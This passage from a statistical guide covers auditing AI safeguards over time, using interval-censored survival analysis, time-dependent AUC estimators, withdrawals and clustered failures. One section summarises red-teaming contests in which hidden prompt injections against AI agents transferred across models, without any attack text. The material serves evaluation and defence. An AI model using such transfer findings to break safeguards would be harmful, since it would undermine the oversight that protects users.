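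The alternative is to follow the service through its updates. Time is measured from launch and does not reset when the developer changes the safeguards. The first failure is the earliest moment at which testers could have broken whichever version was then live. This suits customers, who usually see one continuous product. It also makes six-month horizons possible, but by then the developer may have replaced the safeguards that were scored at launch months earlier. A low AUC could mean that the score was poor from the start or that it went out of date.

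For most audits, a reasonable compromise is to treat a service as one deployment through changes to its safeguards and to count a new deployment when the developer replaces the underlying model. The auditor should write down this rule before the first round and log every update, so that another analyst can repeat the analysis with the stricter definition.

Restarting the clock at every update also creates the same difficulty for the analyst as a product withdrawal does. Developers often update safeguards because they suspect a problem, so the old version may leave service just when it is most likely to have failed.

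### Withdrawals that hide failures

If testers find no safeguard failure in a deployment at month 3 and the developer withdraws it at month 5, its safeguards may have held until withdrawal or failed undetected in the last two months. Withdrawal is a competing event because it ends the deployment before the auditor can observe a failure.

Dementia researchers often face this problem, since people can develop dementia after their last check-up and die before the next. *A regularized multi-state model for covariate selection with interval-censored survival data* (2025) describes a common shortcut, which dates the onset of dementia to the midpoint between a person's last dementia-free visit and their diagnosis, and treats everyone not diagnosed as censored at their last visit. Earlier research showed that this shortcut biases both the estimated rate of dementia and its estimated links with risk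 factors. Standard competing-risks models don't solve the problem, because they require the type and exact date of each person's first event.

Researchers use an illness-death model instead. For audits, the model would have three states: sound, failed and withdrawn. A sound deployment fails at rate $a$ and is withdrawn at rate $b$, while a failed one is withdrawn at rate $c$. For a deployment last found clean at age $L$ and withdrawn at age $W$, the likelihood of a hidden failure followed by withdrawal is

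$$\int_L^W a\,e^{-(a+b)(u-L)}\;c\,e^{-c(W-u)}\,du,$$

and the likelihood of withdrawal while still sound is $b\,e^{-(a+b)(W-L)}$. Dividing the integral by the sum of the two gives the probability that the deployment had failed.

With $a = 0.1$ and $b = c = 0.05$ per month, that probability is 18% for the deployment withdrawn at month 5. If developers withdraw failed deployments at six times the rate of sound ones ($c = 0.3$), it rises to 51%.

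The rate $c$ is hard to estimate. Medical researchers can see how long people live after a diagnosis, but a developer who has just received a report of a failure will behave differently from one who hasn't noticed it. The model can also fit the data well with unrealistic rates. In their study of ageing, Barrett and colleagues found that a death rate near zero for healthy people could fit well if the other death rates were inflated to compensate. They avoided this by assuming that anyone who died within two years of their last assessment had not become impaired in between.

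Auditors, unlike these researchers, can arrange for a deployment to be tested after it is withdrawn. The developer keeps a working copy, and testers run a closing round on it using only techniques that were available before the withdrawal. If they break it, the failure is recorded as $(3,5]$. If they don't, and the round was up to standard, the deployment was sound when it was withdrawn. Audit contracts should require developers to keep such a copy, since they may otherwise delete it and the evidence would be lost.

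### Which deployments count as survivors

Even when closing rounds reveal every hidden failure, the auditor must decide how to count deployments that left service unbroken before the horizon. Blanche, Dartigues and Jacqmin-Gadda, in *Estimating and comparing time-dependent areas under receiver operating characteristic curves*, give two definitions of specificity. The stricter one compares failures only with deployments still in service and unbroken at the horizon, while the broader one also includes those that left service unbroken before then.

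The choice of comparison group can matter a good deal. Jacqmin-Gadda, Blanche and colleagues (2014), in *Prognostic Score for Predicting Risk of Dementia Over 10 Years*, built a score from cognitive tests on 3,777 people aged 65 or over. The score's AUC was 0.81 for distinguishing people who later developed dementia from those who were alive without dementia ten years later, and 0.75 when the comparison group also included people who had died without a diagnosis.

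An audit could produce a similar gap:

| Status at month 6 | High scorers | Low scorers |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | 40 | 15 |
| Withdrawn unbroken | 30 | 5 |
| In service and unbroken | 30 | 80 |

The AUC is 0.73 under the strict definition and 0.66 under the broad one. The strict definition is better for judging whether the score separates safeguards that fail from those that last. The broad definition is better for an auditor deciding on release day which deployments to watch, because nobody yet knows which ones the developer will withdraw.

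A separate AUC for withdrawal shows whether the score also predicts which products are withdrawn. *Inference about time-dependent prognostic accuracy measures in the presence of competing risks* (Dey, Sebastiani and Saha-Chaudhuri, 2020) computes an AUC for each type of event, using the same comparison group of people who have had no event. The method is for right-censored data and the incident version of the AUC, but the same idea applies to failures seen only at periodic rounds. In the table, the AUC for withdrawal is 0.79, so the score predicts which products the developer will withdraw better than it predicts which will fail.

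### Two ways to estimate the AUC

Without closing rounds, the analyst must estimate the AUC from records in which some failures are hidden. *Receiver operating characteristic curve estimation for time to event with semicompeting risks* (Jacqmin-Gadda, Blanche and colleagues, 2016) compares three estimators for this problem. The first uses inverse-probability weights, so that subjects whose status is known also represent those who dropped out, and it needs an approximation for interval-censored data. The second estimates the whole ROC curve from an illness-death model, and the third uses that model only to estimate the outcomes that censoring hides.

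In their simulations, the weighted estimator had only modest bias, and when the illness-death model was wrong, it sometimes had less bias than the other two. They recommend it for the main analysis, with the filling-in method as a check.

Yang and colleagues came to favour the model-based approach. Their problem arose with men with low-risk prostate cancer whose doctors monitored them instead of treating them at once. The men had biopsies after one year, after two years and every two years after that. About 10% started treatment before a biopsy had found any progression. Treatment acts like a withdrawal here because it ended the monitoring when the cancer might already have progressed unseen.

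Their model-based method splits undefined subjects, as Díaz-Coto and colleagues do, but also allows for competing events. $\Pi(u \mid L)$ is the probability that a deployment sound and in service at age $L$ fails by age $u$, before any withdrawal. The table below applies the rules to audit records with a horizon of 6 months, a failure rate of 0.1 per month and a withdrawal rate of 0.05 per month.

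| Record | Share counted as failed | Share counted as survivor | With inverse-probability weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean at 2, failed at 5 | 1 | 0 | Failure, weighted |
| Clean at 4, failed at 8 | $\Pi(6 \mid 4)/\Pi(8 \mid 4)$ = 0.57 | 0.43 | Left out |
| Clean at 3, withdrawn at 5 | $\Pi(5 \mid 3)$ = 0.17 | 0 | Left out |
| Clean at 4, withdrawn at 7 | $\Pi(6 \mid 4)$ = 0.17 | 0.83 | Left out |
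| Clean at 4, audit ended at 7 | $\Pi(6 \mid 4)$ = 0.17 | 0.83 | Left out |
| Clean at 5, audit ended at 5.5 | $\Pi(6 \mid 5)$ = 0.09 | 0.86 | Left out |
| Clean at 8 | 0 | 1 | Survivor |

The shares do not always add up to 1. A deployment withdrawn at month 5 is not in service at month 6, so it doesn't count as a survivor under the strict definition. In the row where the audit ended at 5.5 months, the missing 0.05 is the chance that the developer withdrew the deployment before the horizon with its safeguard unbroken.

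The 0.17 for the deployment withdrawn at month 5 depends only on the time since its last clean round, so it would be the same whether the developer retired the product to save money or pulled it after noticing strange traffic. In the illness-death example, with the same failure rate, the chance of a hidden failure was 51% when developers withdrew failed deployments much more readily. An auditor should therefore log the reason for every withdrawal and repeat the analysis with a larger share for the suspicious ones.

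The weighted method uses only the top and bottom rows of the table. A failure found at age $R$ has weight $1/G(R)$, where $G(R)$ is the probability that a deployment has not dropped out of the audit by then. If 20% of deployments have dropped out by month 5, each failure found at that round counts as 1.25. Survivors all have the same weight, which cancels out. The weights correct for dropouts but not for intervals that straddle the horizon. Wu and Cook's method handles those intervals by modelling when inspections happen.

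### How often to test, and how far to trust the model

Yang and colleagues compared the methods on 200 simulated data sets of 300 men each, with a four-year horizon. On average, biopsies found progression in 22% of the men, and 9% started treatment early. They also tried ignoring interval censoring and using discovery dates. The table gives the root mean square error (RMSE) of the AUC, which combines systematic bias with random variation between data sets.

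| Time between biopsies | Model-based | Inverse-probability weights | Interval censoring ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 0.3 to 1 year | 0.038 | 0.040 | 0.039 |
| Random, 1 to 2 years | 0.045 | 0.054 | 0.046 |
| Usual schedule | 0.036 | 0.056 | 0.045 |
| Random, 0.3 to 4 years | 0.047 | 0.118 | 0.054 |

These figures come from the version published in January 2026. They replace the earlier figures for the circular weights, which came from the 2025 preprint by Yang and colleagues. In the preprint, the controls were men whose cancer would progress after the horizon and before any treatment. The published version uses the strict definition above, which includes all men who had neither progressed nor started treatment by the horizon. The weighted method was slightly ahead in some settings in the preprint, but the model-based error is lower in all of them in the published version.

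The choice of method hardly matters when biopsies are frequent, but when they are up to four years apart, the weighted method again has too few known cases and its error more than doubles. An auditor who plans to use it should choose a horizon longer than the usual gap between rounds.

Surprisingly, ignoring interval censoring gave less error than the weighted method on every schedule, but it isn't safe for checking predicted probabilities. On the usual schedule, its RMSE for the Brier score was 0.083, compared with 0.015 for the model-based method and 0.087 for the weighted one.

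Spreafico and colleagues also simulated check-ups every 3, 6 or 12 months. Ignoring the gaps between check-ups lowered the incident/dynamic AUC at one year by 0.04, 0.07 and 0.21 respectively. The true value was 0.71, so the estimate with yearly check-ups fell to 0.50, which is chance level. The cumulative/dynamic AUC hardly changed. As with their sarcoma results, the sizes of these errors don't apply to audits.

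Their results also show that a model that assumes the wrong hazard shape can bias the AUC estimate. One of their models assumed that hazards stayed constant for long periods and then jumped, although the true hazards changed smoothly. With yearly check-ups, it underestimated a cumulative/dynamic AUC of 0.59 by 0.05, while the method that ignored the gaps had almost no bias. A more flexible spline model often failed to produce an estimate, especially in the smaller data sets.

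The optimistic bias of Yang and colleagues' model-based method grew as biopsies became rarer. The weighted estimates were less biased but varied more. More data reduce random variation but not bias, so which method has the smaller total error depends on the size of the study.

For example, suppose that with 300 deployments a model-based estimate has a bias of 0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.02, while a weighted estimate has no bias and a standard deviation of 0.056:

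| Deployments | RMSE, model-based | RMSE, weighted |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.050 | 0.112 |
| 300 | 0.036 | 0.056 |
| 1,200 | 0.032 | 0.028 |

The weighted method performs best only in the largest study. This may explain why Jacqmin-Gadda and colleagues, who stressed bias, gave different advice from Yang and colleagues, who also considered variation. Most audits will have far fewer than 1,200 deployments, which favours the model-based method, as long as the model is roughly right.

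The simulations were a fairly easy test of how well the model works when its assumptions are wrong. When Yang and colleagues left out an important predictor, the model-based error rose only from 0.036 to 0.040. In another test, they wrongly assumed that a blood marker changed linearly over time, but its true path was almost linear during the year used for prediction. Neither test simulated anything like a sudden wave of failures after someone publishes a new attack.

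Some methods combine the two approaches, as Wu and Cook's augmented estimator does for inspection data. For right-censored data, *Distribution-Free Selection of Low-Risk Oncology Patients for Survival Beyond a Time Horizon* (2025) adds model-based information about censored patients to a weighted estimate. Unlike Wu and Cook's, the resulting estimator is doubly robust, because its remaining bias depends on the product of the errors in the survival model and the censoring model.

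The analysis of the real prostate cancer data included 812 men, 50 of whom started early treatment during the three years of interest. The model-based AUC was 0.64 and the weighted AUC was 0.68. The true AUC is unknown, but either figure would make the prediction model only modestly useful. The Brier scores differed much more, at 0.17 for the model-based method and 0.07 for the weighted method. Lower Brier scores indicate better predictions, but the weighted method consistently made the score too low in the simulations. An auditor who reported only the weighted results would make the forecasts look far more accurate than they probably were.

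## Failures that strike many deployments at once, and how much data is enough

The estimators so far treat each deployment as independent evidence. But if testers learn one new technique and use it to break twenty deployments in the same round, the auditor mostly learns about that technique. Those twenty failures are much weaker evidence about a risk score than twenty unrelated failures would be.

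### Why deployments fail together

In public red-teaming contests, many attacks that beat one model also worked on others. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which attackers hid instructions in material that an AI agent reads. The researchers reran 2,679 successful attacks on 15 models. The success rate ranged from 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, to 53% on the least resistant. Attacks that had originally beaten Opus worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that attacks also transferred widely in an earlier contest with 22 models, and that models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses.

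Attacks mostly transferred from stronger models to weaker ones, which doesn't necessarily make a risk score less accurate. If each new technique broke every deployment below some level of strength and none above it, many deployments would fail at once, but a good score would still rank the deployments correctly. Weaknesses specific to one base model or developer are a bigger problem, because attacks that exploit them can break both strong and weak deployments.

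Models can also share weaknesses through distillation, in which developers train one model on another's outputs. In *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) counted how many different attacks it takes to break every model in a group. The average for eight models from five developers was 5.4. It fell to 4.1 after the researchers trained all eight on outputs from DeepSeek-R1, and to 3.8 after further training on outputs from Claude Opus 4.6. In a separate group of ten small models, training on DeepSeek-R1 outputs reduced a similar measure of the group's resistance by 15% but the models' individual resistance by only 5%, so testing each model separately would have missed most of the change.

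Testers also carry knowledge from one deployment to the next. Dziemian and colleagues ran a contest in which one participant supplied 63 nearly identical attacks that between them worked on nine models. They warn that such copying may make attacks seem more transferable than they are. Professional red teams also reuse successful attacks, so an auditor should expect the same clustering in their results.

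To account for shared failures, the auditor has to group deployments into families that tend to fail together. The developer's name may be a poor basis for grouping, though it is an obvious one. Helm and colleagues mapped models by the similarity of their answers and found that defences designed for a model's nearest neighbour on the map protected it better than defences designed for other models from the same developer. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) compared 20 open models and found no pair with very similar internal representations but poor transfer of attacks between them. Some dissimilar pairs also shared weaknesses, so grouping by similarity will miss some links.

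Different developers' models also make the same mistakes in other tasks. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. Those figures can't be applied to safeguards, and part of any such correlation may come from differences in question difficulty. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that two models that succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones will agree more often than chance, even if neither depends on the other. Similarly, deployments with nothing in common may all fail in a round with an unusually strong red team, so their failures can't be counted as independent evidence about the score.

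### Standard errors and sample size

Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, give a formula for the standard error of an AUC when subjects are independent. With $A$ for the AUC, $n_1$ for the number of failures and $n_0$ for the number of survivors, it is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A) + (n_1-1)(Q_1-A^2) + (n_0-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_1 n_0}}.$$

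$Q_1$ is the probability that two random failures both outrank one random survivor, and $Q_2$ is the probability that one random failure outranks two random survivors. These terms are needed because each deployment appears in many pairs, so 400 pairs hold far less information than 400 separate comparisons. Hanley and McNeil suggest the approximations

$$Q_1 = \frac{A}{2-A}, \qquad Q_2 = \frac{2A^2}{1+A},$$

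which assume a particular shape for the distribution of scores. They found that other shapes gave similar standard errors.

With an AUC of 0.75, 20 failures and 20 survivors, $Q_1$ is 0.60, $Q_2$ is 0.64 and the standard error is 0.078. The 95% confidence interval, 1.96 standard errors on either side of the AUC, runs from about 0.60 to 0.90, so the score could be anywhere from barely useful to excellent.

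Families widen the interval further. If every family has $m$ deployments, the variance is multiplied by approximately

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho,$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between two family members in how much each raises or lowers the AUC. Sixty deployments in 12 families of five, with $\rho = 0.5$, have a design effect of 3. They are worth about as much as 20 independent deployments.

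| Deployments | Failed | Grouping | 95% interval for an AUC of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 | Independent | 0.60–0.90 |
| 60 | 30 | Independent | 0.63–0.87 |
| 60 | 6 | Independent | 0.52–0.98 |
| 60 | 30 | 12 families of five | 0.54–0.96 |
| 200 | 100 | 40 families of five | 0.63–0.87 |

All these figures assume that every deployment's status at the horizon is known. Interval censoring leaves some statuses unknown, so the true uncertainty is larger.

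The total number of deployments can be misleading, as the third row shows. When only six have failed, the AUC depends heavily on where those six rank, and adding more survivors would help only a little.

To estimate an AUC of 0.75 to within 0.10, an auditor needs about 46 failures and 46 survivors if deployments are independent. If only 10% fail by the horizon, the total rises from 92 to about 330. If half fail and the design effect is 3, the auditor needs 276 deployments in about 55 families. Few auditors will have access to that many deployments.

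Adding more deployments from the same families soon adds little information. With 12 families and $\rho = 0.5$, the equivalent number of independent deployments cannot exceed 24, however large each family is. An auditor with a budget for ten more deployments should therefore choose ones with new base models and new developers.

Families of unequal size raise the design effect further. If one developer had 38 of the 60 deployments and eleven others had two each, the design effect would be about 13, and the study would provide less information than five independent deployments.

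### When the shared cause is linked to the score

Widening the interval is enough to account for shared failures only if those failures are unrelated to the score. Suppose four developers have ten deployments each, and one developer, M, has the ten deployments with the highest scores. By month 6, a single new technique has broken all ten of M's deployments. Of the other 30, 10 have failed and 20 have not, and the score does no better than chance at separating the two groups.

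M's ten failed deployments all have higher risk scores than the 20 survivors, and the other ten failures score higher than a survivor half the time, so the AUC is 0.75. The ordinary interval of 0.60 to 0.90 excludes 0.5, so the score appears to work. But if nobody had discovered that technique and M's deployments had all survived, the AUC would have been 0.33.

M's safeguards may have failed because they were as weak as the score indicated, or because somebody happened to study them. We can't tell which from the records, because they contain only one such event. Ten times as many deployments from the same four developers, with the same pattern of failures, would narrow the interval to 0.70–0.80, but the result would still depend on that one technique. If the technique had instead hit a developer with low scores, a score that predicts failures well would have appeared to predict them poorly.

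### Resampling whole families

The bootstrap can allow for families if the analyst resamples whole families instead of single deployments. The middle 95% of the recalculated AUCs is the confidence interval. Each recalculation should refit the survival curve used to weight undefined deployments, since that curve is also an estimate.

Pang, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Nonparametric bootstrap methods for interval estimation of the area under the ROC*, compared resampling individual samples with resampling whole animals for a blood test in pigs. They simulated 100 animals with six samples each. When samples from the same animal were substantially correlated, resampling individual samples gave 95% intervals that contained the true AUC only 55% to 82% of the time. Resampling whole animals raised this to about 94%.

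Their simulations also provide a check on the design effect formula. When an animal's infection status never changed and its test results had a correlation of 0.45, the formula predicts intervals 1.8 times as wide as the ordinary ones, and the actual ratio was about 1.7. When most animals had samples from both before and after infection, the ratio was only about 1.5. Families therefore widen intervals the most when their members have similar scores and also fail or survive together. If some members fail and others survive, part of the shared effect cancels out.

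Pang and colleagues had 100 animals to draw from, but an audit may have only a few families. With the four developers in the example, M is missing from 32% of the resamples (AUC about 0.50). It appears once in 42% (about 0.75), twice in 21% (about 0.88), and three times in 5% (about 0.95). In the remaining 0.4%, all four draws are M, so there are no survivors and the AUC is undefined.

The resulting interval, roughly 0.50 to 0.95, mainly reflects how many times M was drawn. It still excludes the 0.33 that would have resulted if M's safeguards had held, because M fails completely in every resample that includes it.

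Even a dozen families is a small sample, so a common rough correction replaces the multiplier of 1.96 with one from the $t$ distribution, which is 2.20 for 12 families. That widens the earlier interval of 0.54–0.96 to 0.51–0.99. The correction doesn't help if one family dominates the study, so an auditor should report the size of the largest family.

Resampling families also fails when a technique affects several of them. Suppose a technique published in month 5 breaks deployments from six of 12 families in the next round. The bootstrap treats the failures in different families as independent, so its confidence interval is again too narrow. Resampling rounds doesn't work well either, because a deployment belongs to one family but passes through several rounds, and splitting up its rounds would destroy the interval $(L,R]$.

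The cautious solution is to merge all the families that one technique affected into a single group. But a technique that broke something in every family would leave only one group, which is too few to calculate an interval. Helm and colleagues' map has a similar problem because its 82 models fell most naturally into three clusters.

Radiology studies have the same crossed structure when several radiologists read the same scans. *Multi-Reader Multi-Case Studies Using the Area under the Receiver Operator Characteristic Curve* explains that results are correlated both within scans and within readers. After one radiologist has read 20 scans, having a second radiologist read the same 20 adds more information than having the first read 20 more. An audit with one red team is like a study with one reader. Resampling deployments cannot show what a different team would have found, so a second team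 would be worth the cost even if it tested only some of the deployments.

### Frailty models

A shared-frailty model describes the dependence explicitly. Each family $g$ has an unseen multiplier $u_g$, called its frailty, which raises or lowers the hazard of all its members:

$$h_{gi}(t) = u_g\, h(t \mid x_{gi}).$$

Given the frailty, the members fail independently. For interval-censored records, the likelihood of a whole family is

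$$\int_0^\infty \prod_{i} \bigl[S(L_i \mid x_i)^u - S(R_i \mid x_i)^u\bigr] f(u)\,du,$$

where $S(\cdot \mid x)$ is the survival function for a family with a frailty of 1 and $f$ is the distribution of frailties. Analysts often choose a gamma distribution with a mean of 1 and estimate its variance.

With a hazard of 0.1 per month and a frailty variance of 1, a deployment has a 38% chance of failing by month 6. If we learn that another member of its family failed by then, the chance rises to 55%, because the family is probably fragile. The model can use this higher chance to estimate the weights of undefined deployments.

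With 12 families, however, the analyst has only 12 frailties from which to estimate their spread. The standard model also assumes that frailty is unrelated to the score. M violates this assumption because all its deployments have high scores and all fail, so the model can't separate the effect of the score from the effect of M. Finally, the model assumes that frailty stays constant over time, but a new technique can suddenly make a strong family weak.

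### Leaving things out and comparing like with like

A simpler check is to repeat the analysis, leaving out one family at a time. In the example, the AUC falls from 0.75 to 0.50 without M. This shows that one developer accounts for the whole result, though it doesn't prove that 0.50 is right.

Leaving out a technique is harder. The analyst can't count the deployments broken with it as survivors, because testers might have broken them another way. If the testers stopped after their first success, the outcomes for M's ten deployments become unknown, and the AUC could be anything from 0.33 to 0.75. An auditor could reduce this uncertainty by asking testers to try other techniques on a random sample of the deployments they have already broken.

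Leaving out a round checks whether the result depends on when that round took place. The analyst moves each failure found in that round to the next scheduled one, as for a missed round. This works only if testers repeated the break at the next round or can still repeat it on a frozen copy. If they stopped testing after the failure and have no frozen copy, the analyst doesn't know when they would have found it. Leaving out a round also doesn't remove the effect of a new technique that testers would have used at the next round anyway.

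Another approach is to count only pairs in which the failed deployment and the survivor come from the same family. Differences between developers then can't affect the AUC. M's deployments drop out because all of them failed, which leaves no survivors to pair them with. This approach discards most of the pairs. With 60 deployments in 12 families of five, half of the deployments having failed, there are 900 pairs overall. If failures within a family have a correlation of 0.5, only about 30 of those pairs come from the same family.

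The within-family AUC helps a developer decide which of its own products to retest first, but it omits the cross-family pairs that a regulator needs to compare developers. The analyst can also restrict the AUC to pairs tested in the same round, for the same reason as restricting it to releases from the same quarter.

### Comparing two scores

An auditor may also want to know whether a new score predicts failure better than an old one. Hanley and McNeil calculated how many subjects this comparison needs if each score is tested on a separate group. An 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 0.75 to 0.80, with a one-sided test at the 5% level, requires 565 failures and 565 survivors in each group.

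Testing both scores on the same deployments needs fewer, because the two AUCs tend to be too high or too low together. The researchers' follow-up, *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983), uses this correlation to reduce the standard error of the difference. *Sample size and power analysis for ROC AUC differences in diagnostic tests* gives the variance as

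$$V(\hat{A}_1 - \hat{A}_2) = V(\hat{A}_1) + V(\hat{A}_2) - 2\,C(\hat{A}_1, \hat{A}_2),$$

where $C$ is the covariance between the two estimates.

Suppose two scores have AUCs of 0.80 and 0.70. If each AUC came from a separate group of 60 independent deployments, half of which failed, the interval for the difference of 0.10 would run from −0.07 to 0.27. If both AUCs came from the same 60 deployments and had a correlation of 0.7, the interval would run from just above 0 to 0.20, which is weak evidence that the first score is better. A design effect of 3 would widen this second interval to −0.07 to 0.27.

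The bootstrap can handle the pairing and the families together:

1. Keep only the deployments that have both scores.
2. Draw whole families with replacement, keeping both scores and the interval for each deployment.
3. Refit the survival curve, calculate both AUCs from the same weights, and record the difference.
4. Repeat this about 2,000 times and take the middle 95% of the differences.

Both AUCs must use the same weights. If the weights for each AUC came from a model based on that score alone, deployment C might count as 0.7 of a failure for one score and 0.4 for the other. Part of the difference between the AUCs would then come from the weights rather than the scores. The analyst can avoid this by using weights that ignore both scores or weights from a model that includes both.

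If every deployment has a round at the horizon, *ROC analysis of clustered data with R* provides a ready-made function that can be used instead. The function applies a method Obuchowski published in 1997 and can compare two scores on clustered data. It stops with an error if any outcome is missing, so it can't handle deployments whose outcome is undefined. It also doesn't correct for a small number of families or for techniques that affect several families.

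### What a report should state

A reader can't judge an AUC of 0.75 without knowing how many deployments, families and techniques it is based on. The table lists what a report should state, with example entries from an invented audit.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Failure standard and horizon, with the date they were fixed | 40 of 50 listed requests within 20 hours; 6 months; fixed in January |
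| The score and when it was recorded | Success rate of known attacks, recorded before each release |
| Status at the horizon | 24 failed, 26 had not, 10 undefined |
| Families and how they were defined | 12, by base model; the largest has 9 deployments |
| Techniques behind the failures | 7; one of them caused 11 of the 24 known failures |
| Lowest and highest possible AUC | 0.58 and 0.88 |
| Estimated AUC, with weights that ignore and use the score | 0.74 and 0.77 |
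| Confidence interval and what was resampled | 0.52 to 0.95 for the estimate of 0.74; whole families |
| AUC without the most influential family | 0.61 |
| AUC within families and the number of pairs | 0.58, from 31 pairs |
| How rounds were timed | By age; 4 extra rounds after leaks |
| How often testers found planted weaknesses | 7 of 10 in high-scoring copies, 5 of 10 in low-scoring ones |
| Patches and withdrawals | Patches allowed; 5 withdrawals, each with a closing round |
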